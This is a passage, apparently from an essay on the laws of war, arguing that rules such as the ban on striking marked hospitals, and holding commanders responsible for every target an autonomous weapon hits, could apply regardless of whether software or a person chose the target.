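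Some rules avoid that problem because they apply no matter who or what chose the target. A strike on a marked hospital is illegal whether or not the drone had a pilot, and investigators can establish what it hit without examining its software. States could also hold the commander who launches an autonomous weapon responsible for whatever it hits, as if he had picked each target himself. Commanders would then have reason to restrict the weapon to small areas and recognisable targets. This rule would not keep autonomous weapons off the battlefield, and it depends on armies prosecuting their own officers, which they seldom do during a war.
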